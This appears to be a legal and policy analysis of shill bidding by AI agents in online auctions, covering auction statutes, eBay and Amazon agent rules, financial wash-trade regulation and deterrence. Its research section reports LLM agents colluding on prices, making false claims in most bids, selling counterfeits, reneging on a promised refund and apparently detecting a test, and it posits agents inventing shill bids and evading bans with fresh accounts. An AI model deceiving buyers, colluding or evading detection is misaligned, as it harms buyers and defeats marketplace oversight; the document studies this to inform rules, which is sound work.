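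A marketplace rule on this model might treat a bid made without notice by a seller's agent on the seller's own lot as a violation, whatever the seller intended. That would easily cover arrangement B. It could also brand someone who only wanted help selling a watch as a cheat, and careful sellers might give up useful agents to avoid the risk.

Much of this unfairness disappears if the consequences depend on fault. An objective standard seems right for refunds, because an innocent seller who returns the extra $150 loses only what the shill bids brought in. It seems much less right for prison, so prosecution would require knowledge, as would a ban. A fine would require carelessness. Auction law already works this way to some extent, because a buyer can cancel the sale or claim the lower price without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

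### When one vendor serves both sides

In arrangement C, the vendor is a company, so agency law can apply to it directly. The winning buyer paid $150 extra because their own agent raised the price.

Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, compare AI shopping agents to estate agents. They argue that one agent can't serve both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest, and that AI agents should owe their users the same loyalty as human agents do. They cite a University of Washington and Princeton study of AI models with advertising incentives. In most cases, the models steered users toward a sponsored product over an identical one, even at double the price.

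Customers who accept terms that let the vendor also work for the seller have not thereby agreed to let it raise the price with invented bids, though the vendor may argue that they have. Many American states allow an estate agent to act for both sides if both give informed consent. But a human agent who used invented bids to raise a client's price would normally have to compensate the client and could lose the fee. On the same reasoning, the winning buyer could claim the $150 and the vendor's commission.

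The seller's responsibility is less clear. A seller who hired the vendor to run the sale may have to answer for the vendor's deception, as any principal may for an agent's fraud. If the seller only bought a listing tool, the vendor looks like the main wrongdoer, although a court might still make the seller return the extra money the fake bids brought in.

A vendor is harder to blame in arrangement B, where the agent came from a company that took no part in the auction. The company will say that it can't foresee every use of a general-purpose product and that the seller was better placed to set limits. This argument is fairly convincing from a firm that only built the underlying AI model, but less so from one that sold the agent as a sales tool and could have blocked it from bidding on its user's lots. California's ban covers developers as well as users, and a seller there can still argue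 that the developer should bear part of the blame. UNCITRAL's model law does not change claims against vendors.

A vendor's terms may limit what the seller can recover, but they don't bind a deceived buyer who never accepted them. Product liability law gives that buyer little help. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product but does not cover purely financial losses.

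### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI agent with only a sales target will place shill bids. The closest experiments tested other kinds of market misconduct, with instructions ranging from a plain profit goal to open encouragement to lie. Only the plain profit goal matches arrangement B.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave AI sellers something close to a plain goal. The sellers' instructions told them to maximize profit and didn't suggest that they collude. Five sellers traded with five AI buyers in a simulated metals market for 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The sellers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a mixture of the two.

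GPT-4.1 sellers tried to coordinate more often when they could message one another. The average price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the margins of error overlapped, with only ten sessions of each kind. Sellers also made less total profit on average when they could message, so they did not collude especially well.

In another version, a chief executive sent the sellers a message threatening to decommission any that failed to keep up healthy margins. The average price rose to $96.26. On its own, a warning that an overseer was reading their messages lowered the average to $86.24, but when the sellers received both messages it was $96.16. The pressure seems to have outweighed the risk of punishment. However, the chief executive also said that management was tracking their average price, so some sellers may have held out for high prices simply because their boss wanted them.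 A seller in arrangement B who demands $950 and threatens to replace the agent would create a similar situation.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machines in a simulation. They were told to do whatever it takes to maximize their bank balance after a year, which goes somewhat beyond a plain profit goal. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had organized price-fixing with its competitors, including a price of $2.50 for standard items. In the single-player version, the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model had detected that it was in a simulation, so it might have acted differently with real customers.

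*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with and without permission to lie. The agents bid as contractors pitching for work, not as buyers bidding on goods. The study tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, in 50 scenarios, and GPT-4o checked each pitch against the bidder's true costs and abilities. When the instructions told the bidders to be persuasive and did not mention deception, 84 to 94 percent of single pitches contained at least one false claim. Permission to lie made surprisingly little difference, raising the range to 90 to 98 percent.

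These rates probably overstate how often agents would lie in an ordinary sale, because the researchers designed the scenarios so that agents would lose out by being honest. In one, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants. The watch seller's agent could face the same problem, because honest bidding can't bring in $950 if the second-highest bidder stops at $800.

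Ying and colleagues also let agents review their results and rewrite their strategies. Some received advice not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation, although their original instructions still allowed lying. Gemini and Kimi K2 then made false claims in about 40 percent of their turns, compared with 82 percent for Gemini without the advice. But they made more false claims in those turns, over five per session instead of about 3.7. Telling an agent to be honest may not be enough, which is a reason for the seller to restrict the agent's accounts as well.

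In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who could pass off poor goods as good ones. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, an older model, traded for ten rounds. The sellers' goal was profit. They did not have to think of cheating themselves, because their instructions let them advertise any quality and showed that cheating earned $6 a unit, against $4 for an honest sale of good goods.

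When ratings were the only check on sellers, about 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13 percent, were counterfeit. The agents were more honest than purely profit-seeking sellers, who would have cheated every time. The paper also reports that every seller planned to cheat in the last round and that 63 percent would take a new identity to escape bad reviews. Both figures come from multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations, not from the sellers' behavior, and the identity question told sellers that they had already committed fraud.

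The experiments show that an agent with a demanding sales goal may well do something dishonest that nobody asked for, but they don't show how often it would invent a rival bidder. The models in the three academic studies were a generation or more behind those on sale at the end of 2026, and newer ones could be more honest or better at finding tactics. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by giving agents a reserve price they could not honestly reach and the ability to open accounts, then counting how many bid on their own lots with and without a rule against it.

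For negligence, courts generally require that someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. If the kind of harm is "the agent deceives buyers to get a better price", a vendor that follows this research would struggle to claim in 2026 that it couldn't have foreseen it. A private seller with one old watch could claim that more believably. An operator can weaken the seller's claim by warning every seller who connects an agent that it may try to bid on their lots, and by asking them to confirm that they have blocked it from doing so.

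## Check what marketplace rules already forbid

Marketplaces can forbid more than the law does, because users accept their rules when they open an account. eBay's rules are especially useful because eBay runs auctions and has separate rules on shill bidding and AI agents.

### How eBay's policy differs from the statutes

Under both auction statutes, what matters is whether the bid was the seller's and whether bidders had notice of it. eBay looks mainly at the bidder's connection to the seller, and its *Buyer rules overview* for Ireland requires bidders to be "wholly independent from the seller". Employees can't bid on their employer's listings even if they want the item and would pay for it in full, although such an employee wouldn't be a shill under Kershen's test.

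eBay bars insiders from bidding partly because they may know things about an item that other bidders don't. Friends and relatives can still buy at a fixed price through Buy It Now, where they can't push up anyone else's bid.

eBay's national sites differ on how much depends on motive. On the Canadian site, eBay's *Shill bidding policy* prohibits anyone, including "online connections", from bidding with the intent to artificially raise an item's price or desirability. A longer Australian version of eBay's *Shill bidding policy*, updated in January 2024, bars people who know the seller from bidding at all. Both versions ban employees' bids and bids from a seller's second account, whatever the motive.

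The policy also bars members from bidding on or buying an item to improve its search standing or the seller's feedback. This ban applies to fixed-price sales too, which neither auction statute covers. If a seller's agent buys the seller's own watch at the listed price to move it up the search results, the seller has broken eBay's policy even though there was no auction.

eBay forbids sellers to bid on their own listings, even if they notify buyers, and a seller who wants a minimum price has to set a reserve. The open agent in arrangement D therefore breaks eBay's policy even though it is lawful with proper notice. The policy gives deceived buyers less than the law does. eBay may cancel the listing, suspend the seller (permanently, even for a first offense) or refer the case to the police, but the policy doesn't give the buyer the right to pay the price of the last honest bid.

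### eBay's four examples, with software in them

The Australian version illustrates shill bidding with four short stories about people, two of which would apply equally if software placed the bids. Sally fears that her car will sell for too little and bids on it from a second account. If an agent placed the bids, the account would still be hers, as in arrangement A. Bob sells in high volume and has someone bid on his auctions to create a hidden reserve. An agent could do the same on thousands of listings at once, and it would still be serving Bob's purpose.

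In the third story, John's girlfriend Jane bids on the computer he is selling without meaning to buy it, and a buyer, Dan, overpays by outbidding her. If John had told an agent to do this, his case would be the same as Sally's. But if he had given the agent only a revenue target and it came up with the bids itself, as in arrangement B, he would not have meant to raise the price the way Jane did. A rule based on intent fits that case badly.

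The ban on bidding from another account fits better if eBay treats an account the agent opened as John's. The Australian version supports this to some extent, because it makes members responsible for anything that happens with their accounts, and not knowing the rule is no excuse. But it's still unclear under that version who is responsible for an account that software opened under an invented name.

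In the fourth story, Ben bids on products sold by his employer, Jean, and has information that outsiders lack. Suppose Jean replaces Ben with an AI sales tool, and the tool's vendor also lets outside buyers use it to bid. The tool may have Jean's stock records and minimum prices, so eBay's concern about inside information fully applies. But the tool is not an employee, friend or relative, and the buyer may never have heard of Jean.

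This is close to arrangement C. eBay could argue that a buyer who bids through Jean's own sales tool isn't "wholly independent" of her. But a few AI models power a large share of all agents, so sharing a model can't be enough to make two strangers connected. A better test is whether the software bidding for the buyer also takes instructions from the seller or has the seller's private information.

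eBay already has advice for human intermediaries that could apply to such a vendor. It recommends that "trading assistants", who sell on other people's behalf, put a ban on shill bidding in their contracts. If they learn of shill bids, they should cancel them and report them to eBay.

### eBay's rules on AI agents

eBay's user agreement already banned robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of using the site without permission. On February 20, 2026, eBay added some examples, which Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* reproduces. They are "buy-for-me agents", "LLM-driven bots" (bots that run on a large language model, like the ones behind chatbots) and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

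The words about human review seem to limit only the last example. Even if they limit all three, the general ban on automated access remains, so a seller can't avoid the ban by personally approving each of an agent's shill bids. The ban covers access "for any purpose", including selling as well as buying.

eBay has put similar restrictions in its robots.txt file, where websites list the bots they don't want. The file names companies including Perplexity, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*. Compliance with such files is voluntary, and a seller running a shill agent has no reason to comply.

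eBay enforces the ban selectively. Meta's Muse had been searching listings, not bidding, when it lost access in November 2026. Apetrei reports that the block was inconsistent and that Muse sometimes sent users to other sites that mirrored eBay's listings. eBay said that the block was not a blanket ban, that the company allows some agent-assisted browsing, and that it is talking to potential partners. It did not explain why it had blocked Muse.

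In October, more than 20 new listings quickly appeared on the eBay account of Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer who was trying out an AI assistant called Instinct. eBay concluded that someone had hacked him, removed the listings and locked the account, according to Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026). The listings were conspicuous because they appeared so quickly. An agent that placed one bid every few minutes from a separate account would be harder to notice.

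Depop, a secondhand fashion marketplace that eBay bought from Etsy in 2026, will adopt almost the same wording for US users on January 1, 2027. *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions* (Morton, 2026) notes that sellers may still use tools that list an item on several sites at once. Depop's terms for other countries don't mention AI agents, but they keep an older ban on bots and unauthorized software, so the practical difference may be small.

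### Amazon's agent terms and Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon focuses more on making agents identify themselves. Its *Conditions of Use*, dated May 30, 2025, define an agent as software that acts with some autonomy for any person or entity, which covers sellers' agents as well as buyers'. An agent must give its name with every request to the site and answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. It must not imitate human typing or bypass tests designed to keep bots out. Amazon can also tell any agent to leave the site.

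In March 2026 Amazon added an agent policy to its seller contract. The policy requires automated systems to identify themselves and to stop using Amazon's services on request, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*.

The Conditions of Use require an agent to give its own name, but not its principal's. If an auction site copied these terms, a shill agent could obey them all, labeling itself as an agent and truthfully answering that it is a computer, without disclosing that it was bidding for the seller.

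Amazon has also tried to keep agents out through the courts. Its lawyer wrote to the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. According to the letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Perplexity disguised Comet as Google's Chrome browser, and when Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, Perplexity released a version that evaded the block within 24 hours. If a large company's technical block on software it had already identified lasted less than a day, a smaller auction site can't expect much from trying to block software it hasn't yet identified.

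Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping assistant from Amazon accounts. She reasoned that the assistant needed Amazon's permission even when it had the customer's. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned her order. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant works inside a browser on the customer's machine, sending screenshots to Perplexity and receiving instructions back. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the customer is therefore the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason.

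MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10. The case is back in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law both in that case and for its block on Muse, which began on the evening of September 20.

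Under the ruling, US hacking law offers little help against agents that run on a user's own computer, but operators can still enforce their contracts. In a footnote quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges said Amazon could regulate access through its terms for users. A marketplace could therefore enforce its terms against a seller who uses an agent for shill bidding, because the seller is a user who has accepted them, even if the agent's developer has not.

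The court's reasoning also supports treating an agent's shill bids as the seller's own. If a customer who uses Comet is the one entering Amazon's site, a seller who sends an agent to an auction is presumably the one bidding. But the judges limited their decision to "access" under the hacking laws, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much a software provider does for its users, since one that does enough may become the responsible party. The vendor in arrangement C does much more than Perplexity did, because it chooses how far to exceed a customer's limit.

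### Testing the four arrangements

The agent rules mostly cover whether software may use the site, usually for a buyer, while the shill rules are written for a human bidder with some relationship to the seller. The table shows how both sets of rules would apply to the four arrangements, treating Amazon's terms as if they covered an auction site.

| Arrangement | Forbidden by eBay's shill policy? | Forbidden by eBay's ban on unapproved agents? | Forbidden by Amazon-style terms? |
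|---|---|---|---|
| A: the seller orders secret bids | Yes | Yes | Not if the agent identifies itself |
| B: the agent decides to bid secretly | Probably, if its accounts count as the seller's | Yes | Not if the agent identifies itself |
| C: a vendor bids for buyers but favors the seller | Unclear, because the bidders are real customers | Only if eBay has not approved the vendor | Not if the agent identifies itself |
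| D: the agent bids openly for the seller | Yes, despite the notice | Yes | Not if the agent identifies itself |

eBay's agent ban gives the same answer for arrangements A, B and D because all three use unapproved software. It would give that answer for an honest buyer's agent too, so breaking the ban is poor evidence of cheating. The ban also stops applying once eBay approves an agent. If its talks with partners succeed, the shill policy will have to deal with those agents alone, and that policy is weakest on arrangement C, where an approved vendor is most likely to be involved.

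Amazon's terms have the opposite weakness, since an agent can identify itself and still deceive others about who it works for. None of these rules requires an agent to disclose that it is bidding on behalf of the item's seller.

Operators also can't assume that an agent that overbids is a shill. Blaine Nielsen, an executive at the e-commerce company Rithum, warns in E-Commerce Times' *AI Buying Agents Raise New Accountability Questions* that buyers' agents might overbid and inflate prices because they misjudge what an item is worth to the shopper. Their bids would look similar to shill bids in the price record, but the remedy is to limit the agent's spending rather than ban it.

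### Whether the operator wants to enforce the rules

Operators can act on their own findings without going to court. In 2021 eBay removed PWCC Marketplace, then one of its largest sellers of sports cards, after concluding that people associated with the company had placed shill bids. Morton recounts in *Whatnot Says Shill Bidding Activity Down Nearly 80% After Expanding Enforcement* that PWCC denied it and accused eBay of acting unfairly toward a competitor. The two companies increasingly competed in trading cards, authentication and storage. Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, because eBay keeps the details of its investigations private. The case shows that an operator will sometimes give up a large customer's fees, though this customer was also a rival.

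Agent rules create a similar conflict when the operator has its own agent. *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes rules on identifying agents as a legitimate fraud control that could also exclude competitors. Its test is whether the operator applies the same rule to its own and its partners' agents. An auction site that wants sellers to trust its shill rule should therefore apply the rule to its own selling tools too.

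Fees can also discourage an operator from enforcing its rules. If the operator charges 10 percent, it earns an extra $15 when a shill raises the price of the watch from $810 to $960. If the shill wins by mistake, the operator collects one fee on that sale and another when the watch sells to a real buyer. The operator may not have to refund every fee if it catches the seller. An older Singapore version of eBay's *Shill Bidding Policy* lists "forfeit of eBay fees on cancelled listings" among the penalties.

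The usual reply is that the operator loses more from damaged trust than it gains from shill bidding, and eBay's *Marketplace Policy Tutorial* makes this point. This can be true. If a typical buyer spends $2,000 a year, the operator earns $200 in fees from that buyer, which is more than it gains from 13 successful shill auctions like the one above. Tolerating shills would lose money if one cheated buyer in 13 left for a year. Some operators spend heavily on enforcement, including the live-auction app Whatnot, which more than doubled its trust and safety team in a year.

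But buyers leave only if they find out about the shill bidding. An operator that cares about its reputation has a strong reason to stop clumsy shill bidding, which buyers notice and complain about, but a much weaker reason to search for agents that hide well. Searching can also create legal risk for an operator that counts as the auctioneer, because once it finds shill bids, it can no longer claim not to know about them. It can limit that risk by canceling the bids as soon as it confirms that the bidder is linked to the seller, but then it loses the fee.

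## Compare the rules for trading algorithms in financial markets

Stock and futures exchanges have more experience than auction sites with one owner's programs dealing with each other. A big trading firm may run dozens of algorithms in the same market, and sooner or later one of them buys what another is selling. The firm owns what it owned before, but the public record shows a sale. Regulators had to find a way to punish deliberate trades of this kind while tolerating accidental ones.

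### What US law bans

The U.S. Code's *Manipulation of security prices* contains the main ban for securities such as shares. It prohibits trades that don't change the security's real owner, or "beneficial ownership", if their purpose is to create a false or misleading appearance of active trading. It also prohibits entering a buy order for that purpose while knowing that someone will enter a sell order of about the same size, at about the same time and price. This covers two friends who trade back and forth to create that appearance.

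Anyone who bought or sold at a price affected by the manipulation can sue a person who willfully took part. The buyer or seller must sue within one year of discovering the facts and within three years of the violation. Auction law protects outsiders much less, such as someone who overpaid for a similar watch after a shill inflated the last sale.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* covers futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date. It bans wash sales, fictitious sales and trades that cause anyone to record a price that is not "true and bona fide". The section doesn't mention purpose, but CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges, requires intent in its own rule. Its *Wash Trades Prohibited* (2020) explains that a wash trade needs both a wash result (a purchase and sale at the same or a similar price for accounts with common owners)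 and an intent to achieve it. CME can infer intent if the trader reasonably should have known that the trades would produce a wash result.

These bans are a poor fit for ordinary shill bidding, because a shill bid becomes a trade only if it wins by mistake.

FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* is a closer match. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, supervises US brokerage firms. The rule bars these firms from publishing a bid or offer unless they believe it is genuine, so the rule can cover a bid that never leads to a trade.

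The rule also describes a trick much like a shill bid. Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the lowest offer is $10.10. A trader bids $10.05, a second trader joins at that price, and the first trader then sells to the second at $10.05. The first trader's bid has drawn the second into paying more. FINRA bans a frequent pattern of this. Its definition lists the steps and does not mention the trader's intent, whereas the spoofing law used against Michael Coscia requires an intent to cancel the order.

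### Accidents and patterns

FINRA's rule on "self-trades", which are unintentional trades between two orders from the same firm with no change in beneficial ownership, took effect in August 2014. The first draft described "wash sale" transactions as generally not genuine, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change, as Modified by Amendment No. 1* (2014). The final version uses the term "self-trade" and treats such trades as generally genuine, but firms must have procedures to prevent a pattern of self-trades by a single algorithm or by related ones.

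In *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014), FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the same smallest unit in a firm's system of internal controls, since they probably share supervisors or can communicate. The firm can rebut this by showing, for example, that different people supervise them or that barriers keep information from passing between them. FINRA sets no number of self-trades that is always safe, but it is more concerned when they make up a material share of a security's volume.

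CME Group makes a similar distinction. It generally tolerates unintentional self-trades if they are incidental relative to the trader's other activity and the volume in that market. Two algorithms run by different teams may trade with each other if the firm can show that neither team knows of the other's orders. If one team runs both, frequent trades between them may break the rule even if the algorithms decide independently.

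This approach would suit the case of a watch dealer who uses one agent to sell stock and another to buy any watch of a certain model priced below $900. The second agent might bid on the dealer's own listing without anyone planning it. An operator following FINRA's approach would presume that the two agents are related, and would treat one such bid as an accident and ten as a failure to supervise the agents.

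The leniency should not extend to refunds, though. An accidental self-trade on a busy exchange is one of thousands of trades and barely affects anyone else, but an accidental bid in an auction for a single watch could cost the buyer $150.

To find a pattern, the operator also has to know that the same dealer was involved each time. If an agent opens a new account for every auction, as the one in arrangement B could, ten bids by one seller will look like bids by ten unrelated people.

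### Following one order

In the EU, rules made under a law called MiFIR require exchanges to keep detailed records of who and what produced each order. Suppose an investment firm manages a client's money. One of its algorithms decides to buy 500 shares, and another chooses when and how to place the order. The table shows the main identifiers that the exchange would hold under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017).

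| Stage | Identifier | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The firm sends the order | The firm's legal entity identifier, a 20-character code | Which exchange member sent it |
| | The client's legal entity identifier or, for a private individual, a national ID | Whom the order is for |
| | A code for the first algorithm | What decided to buy |
| | A code for the second algorithm | What carried out the decision |
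| The exchange receives it | An order code, time and sequence number | Which order it was and when each event happened |
| The order trades | A transaction code | Which trade resulted from it |

If a person at the firm had decided to buy, that person's national ID would replace the first algorithm's code. The field holds only one of the two, so when an algorithm makes the decision, the exchange's record does not identify a human. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which supplements a related law called MiFID II, requires the firm to be able to identify both the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for every order it sends. The firm needs this information to use its "kill functionality", an emergency power to immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders.

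Regulators can use the client's code to spot one client trading through several firms. However, the exchange records only the client for whom its member submitted the order, so someone who trades through two intermediaries may not appear in the exchange's record.

Before an algorithm trades, the firm must also test it away from the live market, set limits on the price, value and number of orders, and have a person designated by senior management authorize its use. The firm must record who made and who approved each material change. These duties slow redeployment, but the identifiers do more to limit its value, because the codes for the firm and its client stay the same when the firm replaces one algorithm with another under a new code.

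None of these codes stops a self-trade by itself. Exchanges have a separate tool for that, called self-match prevention. Suppose one of a firm's algorithms has a waiting offer to sell ten soybean futures on CME at $10.50 a bushel, and another of its algorithms sends an order to buy ten at the same price. If the firm has registered for CME Group's version of the tool, both orders carry the same ID in field 2362. CME's system detects the match, cancels the waiting sell order and lets the buy order trade with somebody else. The firm can use field 8000 to have the system cancel the new order instead.

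The tool is optional. If the firm leaves the ID off either order, the trade can go through, and CME has to find it afterwards. A separate operator ID, which identifies the person or team responsible for entering the order, can help. The tool also misses some trades in which CME's system derives one of the orders from a combination of contracts, and it doesn't work on orders entered before the market opens.

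Exchanges have different versions of self-match prevention, so the Derivatives Market Institute for Standards published a common standard in November 2025. It calls for a registry of unique IDs, according to Mondo Visione's *Derivatives Market Institute For Standards Publishes Final Standard For Self-Match Prevention* (2025). The standard will help firms that want to avoid trading with themselves, but it won't stop anyone who does so deliberately. The crypto exchange Bybit's tool has the same weakness. Bybit's *Self Match Prevention* explains that the tool works on orders from the same user ID or from a specified group, so it won't stop a trader from trading between two unlinked accounts.

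Human brokers provide some additional protection against wash trades. A broker who receives simultaneous buy and sell orders must ask whether the accounts have common owners, and CME Group warns that a broker who doesn't ask may be found to have taken part in a wash trade.

CME can also punish individual traders overseas. It recently suspended a retail trader in Vietnam for five years over her orders in soybean and soybean meal futures, according to FX News Group's *CME Group suspends Vietnamese retail trader for five years*. She placed the orders in November and December 2023, and CME charged her in August 2025. A twenty-month delay is too long if the offender can return under a new name in minutes, but a ban tied to a known person still works when it comes late.

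### How the European rules treat AI

The EU wrote its algorithm rules before AI agents existed. In February 2026, its markets regulator published non-binding guidance for national supervisors that discusses AI (ESMA, 2026). *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that a firm using someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the rules. The firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the provider's consent.

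Applied to arrangement B, this would make the seller responsible to the operator for the agent's bids, whoever built the agent. The seller would also take on work that a bank can hire people to do but someone selling one watch can't. ESMA wants firms to retest an algorithm after any change that may alter its behavior, which would seem to include a vendor's update to the underlying AI model. It also wants algorithms to be explainable, and CMS notes that many AI tools may not be.

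### Where identification is weak

In crypto markets, where opening another account costs almost nothing, a firm called Gotbit sold false trading volume from 2018 to 2024 to companies that wanted their tokens to look popular. Its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, said in a 2019 interview that he wrote code to trade tokens back and forth so that larger exchanges and price-tracking sites would list them. According to US prosecutors, Gotbit used multiple accounts to avoid detection and kept spreadsheets comparing the volume it created with the genuine volume.

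Andriunin and Gotbit pleaded guilty in March 2025. Andriunin received eight months in prison, and Gotbit forfeited about $23 million in cryptocurrency. Using software to place the trades did not prevent the convictions, since Andriunin had designed it for that purpose. The case resembles arrangement A more than arrangement B.

In a related investigation, the FBI created its own token, NexFundAI, and waited for firms to offer their services. An employee of one firm, CLS Global, told undercover agents that its algorithm traded with itself from many wallets so that nobody would notice. CLS pleaded guilty, lost about $428,000 in fines and cryptocurrency seizures, and had to stay out of the US crypto market for three years. The FBI learned who controlled the wallets by becoming a customer, which was probably easier than inferring this from the trades. A market operator could similarly pose as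 a seller and approach vendors that advertise hidden bidding.

Researchers usually have only the trades, and their estimates depend heavily on what they look for. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025), Sirolly, Ma and colleagues at Columbia University studied Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events by trading contracts. They first looked for wallets that tend to close their positions before the event is decided. They then raised a wallet's score if its trading partners behaved the same way, and repeated this across the network. The method can therefore find groups of wallets in which no two trade directly back and forth.

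One study estimated that about 25 percent of Polymarket's volume over roughly three years was wash trading. The share peaked at nearly 60 percent in one week of December 2024, fell below 5 percent by May 2025 and rose to about 20 percent that October. The site charged no trading fees at the time, users could trade from wallets without giving their names, and some may have hoped that high volume would earn them free tokens later. The study did not accuse Polymarket itself of taking part.

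*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) used a much narrower test on 6.4 million trades in 600 Polymarket markets. The test flagged a trade if the same wallet was on both sides, or if two wallets swapped the roles of maker and taker within 128 blocks (a few minutes) on Polymarket's blockchain. It flagged 0.97 percent of trading in the median market and 22.2 percent in the market with the highest share. The study calls its estimate a lower bound because the test would miss a ring in which wallet A sells to B, B to C, and C back to A.

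The two results conflict less than they appear to, since one is a median across selected markets and the other is a share of all volume over a longer period. Neither study could check its results against a list of wallet owners, so the true figure remains unknown. An operator that knows its customers could get more accurate results with the same methods.

Marketplaces with similarly anonymous wallets can have very different amounts of wash trading, so weak identification does not fully explain it. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024) looked for circular trading on four sites selling NFTs, which are digital collectibles recorded on a blockchain. Wash trading made up 94.5 percent of volume on LooksRare and 84.2 percent on X2Y2, but was minimal on OpenSea and Blur. The study attributes much of the gap to the rewards LooksRare and X2Y2 gave people for trading.

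False trading volume can also lure other buyers. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of tokens based on internet jokes, found strong evidence of wash trading in 282 tokens, about three-quarters of the tokens suspected of it.

### What consumer marketplaces can use

Reid and colleagues sort settings for AI agents by how much governance the agents share. In one setting, several organizations deploy agents under agreed rules, as trading firms do on an exchange. In another, agents operate across public infrastructure with nobody in charge. A consumer marketplace falls between these. It can write rules for everyone who signs up, but it may know little more about them than an email address and a payment card.

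The European duties to test, authorize and review algorithms depend on licensed firms, which have compliance staff and can lose their licenses. At a 10 percent fee, an operator earns $81 when the watch sells for $810, too little to pay for a proper examination of the seller's agent. A vendor that supplies agents to thousands of sellers could bear the cost much more easily.

In financial markets, some firms let clients send orders to an exchange using the firm's trading code. Under the European Commission's rules, the firm remains responsible for that trading. It must check each client's disciplinary history where available, pass every order through its controls and be able to cut the client off. A marketplace could admit agents only through approved vendors on similar terms. It would need to be stricter about resale, because the European rules let clients pass their access on to others without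 the firm having to know who they are.

Order codes require a common format, but a marketplace can set one for its own site without waiting for an industry standard. It could require every bid sent through its API to include a code for the agent and its principal. Agents that use the ordinary website through a browser would bypass this requirement, and a dishonest seller could name a false principal. The codes would therefore help identify honest agents, but they would help catch dishonest ones only if the marketplace has verified the person behind them.

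A marketplace usually has a record of every bid on its own site, with the time and the account, but it has not verified who owns those accounts and cannot see what the same people do elsewhere. A seller banned by one marketplace can start again on another, whereas European regulators can ask several exchanges for records that identify a client by the same code.

Self-match prevention would have to act earlier in an auction than it does on an exchange. An exchange's tool acts when two orders are about to trade, but a shill bid raises the price before that point. An auction site should therefore compare the bidder with the seller as soon as each bid arrives. This check is simpler than an exchange's because each lot has only one seller, and it needs no license or industry standard. It still catches only the links between bidder and seller that the operator knows about.

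Several other financial rules would work on almost any marketplace. An operator can ban bids that aren't genuine and presume that agents run by the same person are related unless that person shows otherwise. It can cap how much a new agent may bid and keep the power to cancel all of its bids at once. It can avoid rewarding sellers for volume, or at least look harder at the sellers who qualify for such rewards. CME Group warns traders in its volume programs to expect extra scrutiny of trades between commonly owned accounts.

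In arrangement C, the vendor's bids for real customers would not be wash trades, because the buyer and seller are different people. The requirement to keep related traders from seeing each other's orders is more useful here. An operator could require a vendor that serves both sides to hide each buyer's limit from the software working for the seller and the software bidding for rival buyers. This would stop the vendor from using the first buyer's $1,000 limit to decide how far to push the second buyer's bid.

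## Work out whether penalties still deter when agents are cheap to replace

CME's five-year ban on the soybean trader in Vietnam can hurt her because it applies to her by name. An auction site usually bans an account, which hurts the person behind it only if the account was worth something to them.

A friend who bids for the seller risks an account that may hold years of good feedback, and a ban also ends the friend's own buying and selling. The friend will probably refuse to help again, and the seller has a limited number of friends to ask. An AI agent has no reputation of its own to lose. If it bids from an account it opened last week, a ban means its controller loses a week-old account, and the agent can return under a new name within minutes.

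### When shill bidding pays

On average, shill bidding pays if

g > p(c + qF)

where g is the average gain per lot, p is the chance that the operator catches the bid, c is the cost of replacing the identity that placed it, q is the chance of attribution after a catch, and F is the penalty on the principal. The formula assumes that the seller keeps the gain even when the operator catches the bid.

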